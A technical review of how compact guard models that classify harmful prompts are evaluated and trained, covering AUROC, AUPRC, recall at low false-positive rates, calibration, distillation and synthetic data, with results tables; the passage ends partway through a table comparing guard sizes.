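Many researchers conclude that AUPRC is the better measure whenever the class of interest is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They prove that

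$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[f(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

where *t* is the score of a random harmful prompt, *f*(*t*) is the FPR with the threshold at *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the share of all prompts that score above *t*. AUROC counts false alarms equally at all these thresholds. AUPRC divides by *q*(*t*), which is small at high thresholds, so it gives more weight to false alarms with high scores.

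Among the ten prompts, a harmless prompt ranks directly above a harmful one in two places, with scores of 0.94 and 0.91 in the upper pair and 0.45 and 0.30 in the lower pair. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC to 0.83, but the AUPRC rises more when the upper pair is swapped (from 0.75 to 0.83) than when the lower pair is swapped (from 0.75 to 0.77).

McDermott and colleagues therefore base the choice of metric on how serious each kind of mistake is. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind. They also recommend it where misses are serious, because the operator will then set a low threshold and mistakes among low scores will matter. They recommend AUPRC where false alarms are much worse than misses, as in choosing a few molecules for costly drug trials. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data, 167 of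 them without a citation.

They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favor groups in which positive cases are more common. In a simulation of two groups with positive rates of 5% and 1%, optimizing AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group. Under the more realistic of two procedures, it also worsened the ranking within the 1% group. The effect was milder on four real datasets. For a guard, the groups might be languages, if harmful prompts are more common in one language than in another.

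*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, since AUPRC is lower on imbalanced data only because it measures something else. This is right about comparing models, but it does not help an operator who takes an AUROC of 0.94 to mean few false alarms. AUROC and AUPRC also both average over many thresholds that no operator would use. Jaspers and colleagues make this point about cancer screening, where neither metric shows how many false alarms doctors would have to handle.

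### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

A more direct measure is recall at a fixed FPR. To compute recall at 1% FPR, an evaluator sets the threshold so that only 1% of harmless prompts score above it, then measures the share of harmful prompts that score above it. Like AUROC, the result does not depend on what proportion of the prompts are harmful, but it describes performance at a setting an operator might use.

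Almost all traffic is harmless, so a 1% FPR means the guard wrongly stops about one message in a hundred. *Gate AI* (2026), a security product's benchmark report, uses a 1% FPR because operators report that people start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. Even 1% can be too high when harmful prompts are very rare, because most alarms would still be false.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses this measure to compare three mid-sized guards on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and the 250 XSTest questions that only look harmful.

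| Guard | AUROC, all prompts | Recall at 1% FPR, all prompts | Recall at 1% FPR, Alpaca only | Recall at 1% FPR, XSTest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.975–0.992 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.944–0.985 | 0.869–0.925 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.800–0.954 | 0.145–0.305 |

The ranges cover three sources of harmful prompts. ShieldGemma trails Llama Guard 3 by only 0.055 in AUROC but catches less than a third as many harmful prompts at a 1% FPR. The look-alike questions account for most of the difference. ShieldGemma's AUROC is about 0.99 when the harmless prompts come from Alpaca, but between 0.76 and 0.86 when they come from XSTest. The lower values already indicate a problem, but an operator could hardly guess from them that the guard would miss 70% to 85% of harmful prompts. The recalls on XSTest are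 imprecise because a 1% FPR allows only two or three false alarms among 250 prompts.

### What reasoning first does to recall

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, tested how this affects recall at low FPRs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning. They then compared two modes, reading the model's probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" either before it wrote anything (direct mode) or after it wrote its reasoning (reasoning mode).

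| Test set | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, direct | Recall at 1% FPR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine sets | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| ToxicChat | 86.7% | 92.6% | 63.0% | 27.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.6% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 19.0% |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 89.2% | 90.4% | 60.2% | 23.7% |
| Aegis | 87.2% | 87.5% | 53.4% | 22.4% |

The average includes five sets of assistant responses, and the other rows are the four sets of prompts. On all four prompt sets, reasoning raised accuracy and cut recall at 1% FPR by more than half. The accuracy figures use a threshold of 0.5, at which the reasoning mode flagged 15.3% of harmless items on average. The recall gap was narrower at a 5% FPR, where average recall was 62.6% in direct mode and 46.0% with reasoning, and the reasoning mode had higher recall on Aegis.

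Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to polarized scores, meaning scores that cluster near 0 and 1. They interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, this probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on, and the average over many false alarms rose in the same way. The reasoning increased the model's confidence in its mistakes, so its wrong verdicts ended up with scores as high as its correct ones.

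Suppose a reasoning guard gives a score of 1.00 to 80 of 100 harmful prompts and to 30 of 1,000 harmless ones. A threshold just below 1.00 gives 80% recall at a 3% FPR. With any higher threshold, the guard would flag none of these 110 prompts, so no threshold gives useful recall at a 1% FPR. If the guard had instead scored those 30 harmless prompts around 0.7, the operator could exclude them and still catch most of the harmful ones. Extreme scores are not a problem if the harmful prompts still rank above the harmless ones.

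*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same pattern in guards that read images as well as text. A reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and at a 1% FPR it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

The effect varies a lot between models. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B had a recall at 1% FPR of 31.8% in direct mode and 29.5% with reasoning. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the only compact model in the Apple study, the figures were 21.7% and 3.5%. The accuracy gain from reasoning is also less certain than it appears from the averages. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning examples lowered its direct-mode accuracy from 80.0% to 76.9%, and this decline accounts for most of the 3.7-point advantage for reasoning.

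Averaging the scores from the two modes was the most successful remedy. Across five untuned models, it kept recall at 1% FPR within about three points of the direct mode's or slightly above it, though the operator still has to pay for the reasoning. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped the reasoning mode, but its recall remained below the direct mode's.

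Asking a model to write its confidence as a number worked much worse than reading token probabilities. For QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model used in direct mode, average recall at 1% FPR was 10.0% with written confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues attribute the gap to the model writing only a few distinct values, which leaves few possible thresholds.

### Calibration

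A guard is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right: among verdicts given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator groups the verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

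If 80 of 100 verdicts have an average confidence of 97% but are right 85% of the time, and the other 20 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 65% of the time, the ECE is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.6%.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of six guards on seven sets of prompts. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, 28.5%. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%, whether or not the verdicts were right.

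Good ranking and good calibration are separate properties. Dividing every score by 100 would ruin a guard's calibration without changing its AUROC, AUPRC or recall at 1% FPR. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard had a high AUPRC but also had a high ECE and gave many wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

The standard way to calibrate the scores is temperature scaling, which divides the gap between the two logits by a constant chosen on labelled data. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.81. In the image-and-text study, one temperature reduced the ECE of a guard that answers directly from 4.3% to 1.5%. Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, uses an input without content to estimate the guard's bias toward one label, then corrects for that bias. Liu and colleagues found it particularly effective for prompts. With two labels, both methods leave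 the order of the prompts unchanged, so neither can improve recall at a fixed FPR.

This casts some doubt on an explanation in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). Several detectors in that study separated attacks from harmless prompts reasonably well overall but did poorly at low FPRs. The paper attributes this largely to calibration, which it did not measure. Poor calibration could be the cause if the thresholds were chosen on other data, but if they were chosen on the test data, the cause must be poor ranking among the highest-scoring prompts.

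Calibration matters when an operator uses the probability itself. With calibrated scores, the rule with the lowest expected loss is to flag a prompt when its probability of being harmful exceeds 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times worse, the threshold is 0.048. But scores stay calibrated only while the share of harmful prompts matches the share in the data used to calibrate them. If a score of 0.90 is correct on a test set where half the prompts are harmful, the same score means a probability of about 0.08 when 1% of prompts are harmful.

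### Setting the threshold on the operator's own traffic

A threshold that gives a 1% FPR on one collection of harmless prompts may give a very different rate on another. At a threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned Apple model in reasoning mode flagged 6.7% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 24.8% in OpenAI Moderation. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls a threshold's ability to keep its FPR on new harmless data "calibration transfer", and warns that curated instructions can differ substantially from what chatbot users type. *Gate AI* checks for this by finding the threshold that gives the target FPR on each data source separately and reporting how much those thresholds vary.

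Compact guards may need this check more than larger ones. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that smaller guards' safety scores varied more between paraphrases of the same sentence, so rewording could more easily move a prompt across the threshold. Training a guard to give better-calibrated confidence may reduce the problem. *UniGuard* (2026) did this with a 0.6-billion-parameter guard, and a confidence cutoff tuned on development data then held up better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

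The safest course is to set the threshold on the operator's own harmless traffic. Only the highest-scoring prompts need labels. For a false alarm rate of about 1%, an operator can score 10,000 recent prompts, read them from the highest score down, set aside the harmful ones, and put the threshold just below the score of the 100th harmless prompt. An operator who skipped the reading would set the threshold too high, because the top 1% of raw traffic may contain many of the harmful prompts that the guard should catch.

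How precisely a sample fixes the FPR depends on the number of false alarms in it. These are approximate 95% confidence intervals for samples with the expected number of false alarms:

| Harmless prompts | False alarms at 1% | Interval for a 1% FPR | False alarms at 0.1% | Interval for a 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 1 | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
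| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

About 1,000 harmless prompts give a rough estimate of a 1% false positive rate (FPR), and 10,000 give a good one. A 0.1% FPR needs ten times as many. An operator who only wants to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1% needs about 300 harmless prompts with no false alarms, or about 3,000 for 0.1%. These numbers assume independent prompts, so a thousand messages from a few heavy users give a less precise estimate than a thousand unrelated ones.

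Most public test sets are too small to measure recall reliably at a 0.1% FPR. The human-labelled test half of ToxicChat has 2,491 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR allows about 25 false alarms and a 0.1% FPR allows two. Chegini and colleagues report ToxicChat recall at 0.1% FPR of 40.1% in direct mode and 7.2% with reasoning. Both figures depend heavily on how the model scores two or three harmless prompts.

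## Training a compact model to detect harmful prompts

Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a guard that ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones. The ranking comes from training, so it depends largely on the starting model, the training prompts, and who or what labelled those prompts.

### From a base model to a guard

Developers first choose a base model to fine-tune. Among small models, encoders have often beaten larger decoders. In the Apple study *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025), ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million parameters, outperformed a Pythia decoder with 2.8 billion. Pythia dates from 2023, and a newer decoder might have done better. A decoder can still suit a company whose servers already run text-generating models, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues point out.

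The next step is to collect labelled prompts. Public datasets contain plenty, but each is labelled under its own policy. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged 24 of them and used Llama Guard 3 to relabel the roughly 97,000 prompts under one set of categories, which took about eight hours on a processor with 8 GB of memory. They also deleted any training prompt that appeared in their test data. Because near copies can also inflate a test score, the company Astroware kept each prompt together with its translations and rewordings, so that either all of them went into the training data or none did. Its report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), covers guards with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

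The developer then fine-tunes the model. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of them. If *W* is a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

where *B* is *d* by *r*, *A* is *r* by *k*, *r* is a small number such as 16, and α is a fixed scaling constant. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained 8.8 million adapter weights for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, or 1.75% of its size. Adapters save memory during training, but they do not make the finished guard any smaller. Full fine-tuning is also affordable at this scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists it for the smaller guard, at eight hours on two H100 processors, although the guard's download page, Astroware's *HaloGuard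 1.0-0.8B*, lists adapters.

The last step is validation on prompts that the model did not train on. *Fence* (2026) describes a simple routine for a 1-billion-parameter decoder and a small encoder, both trained on a single inexpensive T4 processor. The developers made three passes over the data, checked the model on validation prompts every ten steps, and kept the best saved version. Validation prompts have to include harmless ones. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had only harmful prompts in their development set, so they left every threshold at 0.5. Tuning on that set would have lowered the thresholds, with no harmless prompts to reveal false alarms.

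### Cross-entropy and distillation

During fine-tuning, a loss function scores the model's answers, and the training software changes the weights to lower the average loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy. Let *c* be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and let *q* be the probability of "harmful" that the model assigns. Over *n* prompts, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c_i \log q_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-q_i)\right]$$

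A harmful prompt adds 0.11 to the loss if *q*, the model's estimated probability that the prompt is harmful, is 0.9. It adds 0.69 if *q* is 0.5 and 4.6 if *q* is 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many mild ones. A decoder that generates its verdict as text trains on the same kind of loss, the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens in the correct label.

In distillation, a small student also learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. The standard loss, which Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, used for their compact guard, mixes the two sources:

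$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here *p* is the teacher's probability of "harmful", and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the true labels. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term is zero when student and teacher agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

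With only two classes, the mixture amounts to training on a blended label. If *z* is the student's logit for "harmful" minus its logit for "harmless", the slope of the loss for one prompt is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = q - \left[(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda c\right]$$

Training therefore pulls *q* toward the value in brackets. With λ at 0.5, a prompt labelled harmful that the teacher scores at 0.6 gets a target of 0.8. If the teacher scores it at 0.1, perhaps because the label is wrong, the target is only 0.55.

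A student model can learn how close a prompt is to the boundary between harmless and harmful if it trains on the teacher's probability, called a soft score, instead of its yes-or-no verdict. A question about roses and a question about analyzing malware for a company's defenses may both be labeled "harmless". If the teacher scores them at 0.01 and 0.35, the student learns that the second looks much more like a harmful request. In a task with many classes, soft scores also show which wrong answers are nearly right. A binary guard has less to gain because it gets only one extra number per prompt.

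Experiments have given mixed results on how much the teacher's soft scores help. Guo and colleagues got their best results by weighting the KL term 0.6 and the cross-entropy term 0.4, and found that emphasizing the KL term made training steadier. Lee and colleagues varied the softness of the teacher's scores and got the highest AUPRC with hard labels, which give only the teacher's verdicts, so they used hard labels throughout. Soft scores may add little to the verdicts because guards tend to be overconfident, as Liu and colleagues found. With hard labels and λ at 0.5, the target is 0 or 1 where the teacher and the dataset agree and 0.5 where they disagree, which trains the student to express uncertainty about disputed prompts.

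### HarmAug

Lee and colleagues wanted a guard small enough to run on a phone. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the teacher and DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters, as the student. They started with the training split of WildGuardMix, the published dataset used to train WildGuard, but thought its harmful instructions weren't varied enough to teach a small model to recognize new ones.

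Gemma 1.1, a 2-billion-parameter language model, wrote 100,000 more harmful instructions to widen the range of prompts. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each instruction. Each instruction also appeared without an answer, so that the student would learn to judge prompts both alone and with responses. Llama Guard 3 labelled every combination. As a rough check on variety, a clustering program sorted the original prompts into 65 groups and the enlarged collection into 332.

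The student trained for three passes over the data, with λ at 0.5. The first four score columns below are F1, and all DeBERTa scores are averages of three runs.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion (teacher) | 0.806 | 0.486 | 0.855 | 0.685 | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 0.727 | 0.655 | 0.860 | 0.750 | 0.748 | not available |
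| DeBERTa, no added data | 0.709 | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| DeBERTa with HarmAug | 0.724 | 0.628 | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The student had a higher average F1 than its teacher, Llama Guard 3, and came within 0.012 of WildGuard, with a twentieth of the teacher's parameters and about a quarter of its running cost. The teacher was well ahead on OpenAI Moderation and slightly ahead on HarmBench. The student had an advantage on WildGuardMix because it was trained on the other half of that dataset, but its average would still be slightly above the teacher's without it.

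DeBERTa beat its teacher on average F1 even without the synthetic prompts, probably because it also learned from WildGuardMix's own labels. Adding the synthetic prompts raised its AUPRC by 0.040 but its average F1 by only 0.008. This means DeBERTa got better at ranking prompts, but its classifications at a fixed threshold of 0.5 improved little, so an operator would have to choose a threshold carefully to benefit from the better ranking.

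Nearly all of the AUPRC gain came from the two test sets that contain only prompts. AUPRC rose from 0.787 to 0.879 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.684 to 0.755 on ToxicChat. It changed by less than 0.01 on the other two sets, where the guard judges a prompt together with a response. For a guard that only reads prompts, the gain from the added data is therefore about twice the average across all four sets.

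Cruder ways of adding variety helped less. Compared with adding no data, swapping, inserting and deleting words in existing prompts raised AUPRC to 0.816 but lowered F1 to 0.713. The size of the model that wrote the new instructions mattered little. Lee and colleagues tried six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the student trained on the smallest model's instructions had the highest AUPRC. AUPRC kept rising as the number of instructions increased from 20,000 to 100,000, but by less with each increase.

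A small guard is also quicker to retrain when a new kind of attack appears. Neither the student nor the teacher could detect harmful requests written in character codes (AUPRC below 0.5 for both). Lee and colleagues trained adapters for both guards on these requests mixed with WildGuardMix. The student reached an AUPRC above 0.9 on the coded requests in half the teacher's training time and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix, while the teacher still performed poorly. The attack dataset has only 25 examples, so these results are weak evidence of how the student would perform on other codes.

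### Model size when the data are fixed

Lee and colleagues also trained smaller versions of DeBERTa and several other base models on the same data. Many of a small model's parameters are in its embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The table below therefore lists the number of other parameters separately.

| Base model | Total parameters | Without embeddings | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
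|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, extra small | 71 million | 22 million | 0.644 | 0.759 |
| DeBERTa, small | 142 million | 44 million | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| DeBERTa, base | 184 million | 86 million | 0.709 | 0.809 |
| DeBERTa, large | 435 million | 304 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| BERT, large | 335 million | 303 million | 0.686 | 0.784 |
| RoBERTa, large | 355 million | 303 million | 0.704 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2 (decoder) | 494 million | 358 million | 0.691 | 0.706 |

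Each larger DeBERTa model improved on the one before it in both scores. The first two increases in size each roughly double the network outside the embedding table and add about 0.03 to F1. The last makes it three and a half times as large and adds slightly less. Size made the most difference on ToxicChat, where F1 rose from 0.432 with the extra-small version to 0.628 with the large one, compared with a rise from 0.795 to 0.833 on HarmBench. A developer who tested only on openly harmful requests like HarmBench's could easily conclude that the extra-small version, with 71 million parameters, is enough.

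The choice of base model mattered about as much as size. DeBERTa-base had a higher F1 than BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, although each of those models has more than three times as many parameters outside its embeddings. The Qwen2 decoder was the largest student but had the lowest AUPRC. Lee and colleagues did not train a student larger than 494 million parameters on this data, so their results do not show where the gains from size would end.

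### Synthetic prompts with harmless counterparts

HarmAug adds only harmful instructions, but a guard must also learn to allow harmless prompts that look alarming. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues compared neural students with a much simpler one, a logistic regression whose only inputs were short sequences of words and letters. On a test set covering seven categories of harm, its macro F1 was 0.529, higher than that of any neural student. But it also flagged 25.2% of the study's harmless prompts, so its high score came partly from reacting to vocabulary.

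*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a corpus designed to make such shortcuts fail. Astroware generated prompts from a written policy. The policy has 46 parts, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on ordinary subjects, which divide into 2,940 narrow topics. For each harmful topic, it lists the words common to harmful and legitimate requests and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to mistake for harm. For arson, for example, the shared words include "accelerant" and the legitimate uses include fire investigation.

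A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart that keeps the subject and as much of the vocabulary as possible. Only the purpose differs, and the harmless one might be journalism, history or law enforcement. In one example pair on the download page, the harmful prompt is a request to make chlorine gas to hurt people in an office, and the harmless one is a history student's question about an official finding on chlorine attacks in Syria. The 0.8-billion-parameter guard gives the first a 0.99 probability of being unsafe and the second 0.02.

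HaloGuard's training corpus contains about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary. Astroware added role-play framings, encodings and odd formatting to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that HaloGuard would not treat role-play as harmful in itself. To keep the generated text from sounding too tidy, the generator imitated the style of real prompts, including those in the published training sets of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat. This makes the corpus more realistic, but HaloGuard has therefore learned from the style of several datasets that its developers also use to test it.

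Generated data can teach a guard unintended patterns. For an early version, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless prompts too reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the developers first combined all the languages, harmless translations dominated the corpus, and the guard began to miss more harmful prompts in English. In another case, a translation model refused a request in Swahili, an English keyword filter missed the refusal, and it entered the data as a harmless prompt.

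HaloGuard has done well on public benchmarks, but the published scores are for the whole training method and do not isolate the effect of the harmless counterparts. The case for including them rests mainly on the logic of the design. A written policy has a clearer practical advantage because it can be reused. Astroware's *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) applies the same 46-part policy to a guard for assistants' responses, so an operator can compare the verdicts on a prompt and its answer under one set of rules.

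### Training at the natural share of harmful prompts

A developer can keep harmful prompts as rare in the training data as they are in real traffic, or balance harmful and harmless prompts. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 with adapters on prompts from Taiwan, 7.2% of which were harmful, and compared it with guards trained on balanced data. The test set had 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates.

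| Training data | Prompts | Harmful prompts missed | False alarms | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 7.2% harmful | 16,267 | 8 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 5 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| Balanced, without machine-written prompts | 1,078 | 3 | 9 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that training with the natural share of harmful prompts helps a guard avoid false alarms. The evidence is thin, since the first two guards differ by only four false alarms and three misses. Both training sets have about 1,168 harmful prompts, but the balanced set is a seventh as large, so the experiment measures the effect of adding about 14,000 harmless prompts. More examples of ordinary Taiwanese messages might have helped whatever the ratio. The guard also has 8 billion parameters and had already learned the task, so a compact model trained from a general base could give different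 results.

Part of the difference may come from the threshold. In theory, changing the training data from 7.2% harmful to an even split multiplies a guard's odds of "harmful" by about 13, so a prompt that would have scored 0.07 now scores 0.5. Training on balanced data therefore acts much like lowering the threshold, with fewer misses and more false alarms. This effect would not explain the small gap in AUPRC, which does not depend on a threshold.

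The last row of the table gives the results of training without 633 harmful prompts, which a language model wrote by altering harmless ones and human annotators then checked. HaloGuard alters prompts in the opposite direction, but both methods give the guard closely related prompts on either side of the boundary between harmful and harmless. Adding the 633 prompts and a matching number of harmless ones cut false alarms from nine to five and left AUPRC almost unchanged.

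Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept the natural imbalance of their data but penalized mistakes on rare categories more heavily. They multiplied the loss on harmful examples in each category by the square root of the ratio of other prompts to harmful ones, up to 12. For self-harm, with about 1,300 examples, the weight is roughly 8. They tested the weights on a network with 4 million parameters and no pretraining. Without them, its recall fell from 48.7% to 26.0% and its false positive rate from 16.7% to 9.0%. No other component they tested had a clear effect.

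A weight of *w* on harmful examples makes a well-fitted model output 0.5 when the true probability is 1/(1 + *w*), which is 0.11 for a weight of 8. Weighting, like balancing, therefore makes a guard flag more prompts at a fixed threshold. This helps reconcile the two experiments. Without either adjustment, the tiny network flagged too few prompts at a threshold of 0.5, whereas the Taiwanese guard already caught 94% of harmful prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not test whether lower thresholds would have recovered the lost recall.

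### Students that look up examples

A small model stores less knowledge in its weights, and some prompts are hard to judge without background knowledge. Guo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a music app for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A guard that does not recognize the song title may mistake the request for a sign of self-harm. Their system, ADRAG, searches a store of labelled prompts for those most similar to the new prompt and places them before it in the guard's input. An operator can correct a mistake by adding an example to the store, without retraining the guard.

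Retrieved examples can also mislead the model. The harmless sentence "I don't like the black color" might retrieve a racist sentence with similar wording. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the teacher, a ModernBERT with 395 million parameters, on deliberately misleading examples as well as good ones, and on text with typos and scrambled words. They first trained the teacher alone, then together with a 149-million-parameter student, and finally froze the teacher while the student finished learning from its scores.

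In a test with a single training dataset, average F1 over six test sets was 0.557 without lookup, 0.563 with ordinary lookup, and 0.600 when training included the bad examples. The distilled student scored 0.592. On one hate-speech dataset, 71% of the retrieved examples had the opposite label from the prompt. Ordinary lookup lowered F1 on that dataset from 0.528 to 0.471, and training with bad examples brought it back to 0.516. The version trained with bad examples also allowed looser matches, so it retrieved examples for far more prompts, which may explain some of its advantage.

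ADRAG provides the best evidence in this report that distillation improves a small guard model more than direct training does. Guo and colleagues trained the 149-million-parameter model directly, with the same lookup method, and tried 600 combinations of training settings. The best average F1 over ten test sets was 0.792. Distilling the same model from the teacher gave 0.821 after only 100 trials, close to the teacher's 0.831. Choosing the best of many trials inflates a score, but direct training had more trials, so this should have favored it. The search took a lot of compute, and the Apple team had 70 nodes of H200 processors available.

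Guo and colleagues also report that the student achieves 98.5% of WildGuard's performance and does well on eight datasets outside its training distribution. However, according to an appendix, the store of examples included the training portion of each dataset, so the student could consult labelled prompts from the same source as the test prompts, while WildGuard could not. The test fairly represents a guard whose operator has already labelled some traffic, but not one facing an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The scores are also weighted F1, which can look high when most prompts are harmless.

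### Errors inherited from the teacher

A student model trained on a teacher model's labels also learns the teacher's mistakes. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues describe the teacher as a ceiling on the student's performance, and they found two kinds of error in the labels from their teacher, Llama Guard 3. It often failed to flag personal information, even in 1,711 synthetic records created to contain some. It also labeled as safe about 240 prompts from two collections made up entirely of harmful requests. The team corrected the first group with a hand-written rule. For the second, they checked the smaller Llama Guard 3's label and then the original dataset's, and dropped 90 prompts that remained unresolved. The corrections made no measurable difference to the 4-million-parameter student's scores, perhaps because they affected under 3% of the training data.

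Every model that da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested did badly on harmful advice, such as dangerous medical guidance, with an F1 of about 0.20. The researchers blame the definition of the category, because models from 4 million to 8 billion parameters did similarly badly. But all of the student models learned from Llama Guard 3's labels. If Llama Guard 3 labels harmful advice as safe, its students will tend to do so too, whatever their size. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the poor results come from a bad definition or from errors learned from Llama Guard 3.

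Random label errors would be less of a worry. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a 395-million-parameter encoder lost only 0.81 points of F1 for every 10% of training labels corrupted at random. A teacher's errors follow patterns, which a student can learn. On the Taiwanese test set, the original Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of 133 harmful prompts. About 69% of the missed prompts imitated the gossip-style questions popular on local forums, which can disguise an insult as curiosity. A student distilled from it on such data would learn to label these questions harmless.

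True labels can correct this. HarmAug's loss includes WildGuardMix's own labels, but only Llama Guard 3 labels the synthetic instructions. Chu and colleagues had people label local prompts instead. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on 1,078 of these prompts cut the number of harmful prompts it missed from 58 to 3.

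## How compact guards score against 7-billion-parameter guards

On English test prompts, the best compact guards score about as high as guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When developers train the same guard in several sizes, the version with about 1 billion parameters typically scores one to three F1 points lower, on a 0-to-100 scale, than the version with 8 billion. Gaps between guards from different developers are often wider, but they also reflect differences in training data, how borderline prompts are treated and which test sets are used.

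### The same guard in several sizes

The Qwen team built all three sizes of Qwen3Guard from its Qwen3 language models, using one collection of about 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. The guard classifies each item as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find controversial examples, the team trained some guards to flag readily and others to flag reluctantly, then labelled the items they disagreed on as controversial. An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which counts controversial prompts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe.

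The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores in both modes, along with scores for two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma. The table shows the five test sets that contain harmless prompts. The last column also includes SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which cannot reveal false alarms because they contain no harmless prompts.

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average of five | Average of seven |
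|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6 billion, strict | 65.1 | 66.5 | 90.8 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4 billion, strict | 69.5 | 68.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
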